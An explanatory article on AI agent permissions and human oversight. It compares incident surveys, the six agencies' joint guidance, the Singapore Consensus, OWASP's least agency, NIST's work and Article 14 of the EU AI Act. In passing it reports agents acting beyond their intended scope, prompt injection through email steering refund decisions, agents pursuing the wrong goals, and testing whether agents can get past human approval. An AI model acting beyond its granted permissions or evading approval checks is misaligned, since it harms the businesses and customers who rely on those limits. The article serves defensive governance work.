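Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice president, blames companies' reluctance to disrupt a useful agent. He says they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but "that day rarely comes". Microsoft describes a similar pattern, in which a team gives an agent a role with broad read access, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and adds write access without rethinking the role. Both companies sell products that address this problem, but the explanation fits the broad rules that Claude Code users write for themselves.

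### Incident rates and excess access

Zorz writes that the new authority is "already causing trouble", since about three in four organisations had an AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. But the two totals don't show whether organisations that delegated more were more likely to have problems. Of every 100 organisations, 70 had delegated more and 76 had had a problem, so anywhere from 46 to 70 had done both. If it was 46, the organisations that delegated more were less likely to have had a problem than the rest (66% compared with 100%). If it was 70, they were far more likely (100% compared with 20%).

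Even a strong correlation would not show causation. Companies that run many agents have more decisions to delegate and more that can go wrong. Those that audit their agents closely also discover more problems. A company that tightens permissions after an incident would make narrow permissions look dangerous.

The share of organisations reporting a problem also depends heavily on what counts as one. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a survey by the research firm EMA. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers one by Trellix, a security software vendor. A press release carried by AAP describes a third, supported by Rubrik, a data backup and recovery vendor.

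| Survey | What counted as a problem | Organisations affected |
|---|---|---|
| EMA | An agent acted beyond its intended scope | 65% |
| Illumio | Any AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | 76% |
| Trellix | "Insider risk" from AI agents | 95% |
| Rubrik | A disruptive incident related to agents | 98% |

Illumio's figure includes bad advice, and the most common problem, at 35%, was a recommendation that would have created a security risk if followed. Rubrik's survey covered only organisations that already run agents in live systems. In these percentages, a company with one stray email also counts the same as one that lost a database.

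### Guidance from governments and experts

The Australian Signals Directorate has published joint guidance on agents with two US agencies (CISA and the NSA) and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies recommend never giving an agent broad or unrestricted access, and using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken strictly, this would rule out the overnight support agent, which handles customers' orders and the shop's money.

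Much of the agencies' other advice follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principles of least privilege and complete mediation. The agencies add that agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions beforehand, and the system's designers or operators to decide which actions count as high-impact. Their examples include system resets, deletion of critical records and outgoing network connections. A coding agent that asked for approval of every outgoing connection would flood its user with requests. With a list of approved destinations, it would need to ask only about connections to other destinations, which would avoid most of those requests.

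The 2026 Singapore Consensus, the result of a scientific meeting in May, has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its main report sets out research priorities, and a companion report gives ten principles for managing the risks of agents, beginning with least privilege. It divides the work on permissions as follows:

- Agent developers tie permissions to the current task and build the checks that run before each tool call.
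- Deployers, the organisations that use the agent, decide which actions need fresh authorisation and make sure the agent doesn't have excessive access to the computer it runs on.
- Cloud platforms provide isolated environments with restricted files and network access.

For the support agent, the harness maker would build the refund check, the shop would set the $100 limit, and the hosting company would supply the isolated machine. Such a division can still fail where one party's work depends on another's. For example, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its contractor left test machines connected to the internet.

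The contributors accept that nobody can approve every action, and suggest relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. A good record is evidence that the agent seldom fails, but it doesn't lower W(P), the worst harm the agent could do. With looser approval, protection would again depend on the model's behaviour, and the record would be poor evidence about a replacement model. The companion report also leaves out agents that work as built but pursue the wrong goals.

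OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guides to software security, recommends "least agency" in its list of the top ten risks for agentic applications. While least privilege limits what an agent can access, least agency also limits how much it decides for itself. For example, if the courier's records show that a parcel is lost, ordinary software could issue the refund without involving the model, so instructions injected through an email could not influence that decision. Least agency is harder to check than least privilege, because a company can list an agent's permissions but has no standard way to measure how much autonomy a task needs.

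The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its work on agents by collecting advice. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that respondents most often recommended least privilege, isolation and controls that operate while the agent runs. Some respondents sell such controls, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The law firm Pillsbury also describes NIST listening sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors, and a concept paper on identifying agents and authorising their actions.

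### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 is law, but it covers only AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and it doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed it in July 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The law firm Steptoe notes that the delay covers all the high-risk obligations, including those of organisations that use these systems.

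Under the current text of the EU AI Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes being able to understand a system's limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article doesn't require least privilege or human approval of each action. The main exception on approval is remote biometric identification, where two qualified people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

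Article 14 would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not the shop's refund agent. The article also doesn't define how effective oversight has to be. Technical standards should eventually help companies show that they comply, but the standards are late, which is one reason the EU gave for changing the rules.

| Source | Binding? | Permissions | Human approval | Test of compliance |
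|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian-led guidance | No | The minimum for each task | Before high-impact actions | None |
| Singapore Consensus | No | Only what the current task needs | At points chosen by risk and reversibility | None |
| OWASP's least agency | No | No more access or autonomy than the task needs | For high-impact actions | None |
| NIST's work on agents | No | Proposals, not requirements | Proposals, not requirements | None |
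| Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 | No specific rule | Power to override and stop; no approval of each action | None in the article; standards delayed |

### Sign-off and accountability

The six agencies' guidance relies on human approval for the actions where a mistake would do the most harm. The experiments on approvers suggest that an organisation could follow this advice exactly and still let many harmful actions through, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

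Article 14 requires providers to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness alone may not help much. When Li and colleagues gave people only a disclaimer, few noticed anything wrong with a compromised agent.

A more useful test would measure how well approvers catch bad requests. The agencies recommend something similar, regular assessments of whether an agent can get past human approval, but they set no pass mark. An organisation could set one by planting errors in the approval queue and requiring approvers to catch, for example, 90% of them. A supervisor would have to catch 29 out of 29 planted errors to show a catch rate above 90% with 95% confidence. With one planted refund a week, that would take the shop almost seven months, and the result would apply only to bad requests that resemble the planted ones.

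Sign-off can also be justified as a way to establish who is responsible, even when it doesn't catch mistakes. If a named manager approves a $5,000 refund, the company knows who authorised it and who has to explain it. Nandakumara argues that an organisation stays accountable for what its agents do, and says that financial regulators in the UK and Australia expect a named person to answer for the outcomes of AI. Microsoft warns that logs may record which tool an agent called without showing who authorised the action.

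Sign-off can also put the blame on the wrong person. A supervisor who receives 300 requests a night can't examine them properly, yet their name is on every approval. Nandakumara would instead hold the business leader who approved the agent's use responsible for the outcome, and the head of security responsible for the agent's limits.

The most important human approval may therefore be the approval of the permission list. A manager can spend a day deciding on the shop's $1,000 nightly cap, and the payment software will enforce it however tired the supervisor is. Deciding in advance doesn't guarantee a good decision, as Yan's experiment with user-written rules showed. Some decisions also depend on facts that nobody has beforehand. Whether a hospital should overwrite its records from last night's backup, for example, still has to be decided by a person at the time, preferably one who can check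 the backup and has the authority to refuse.
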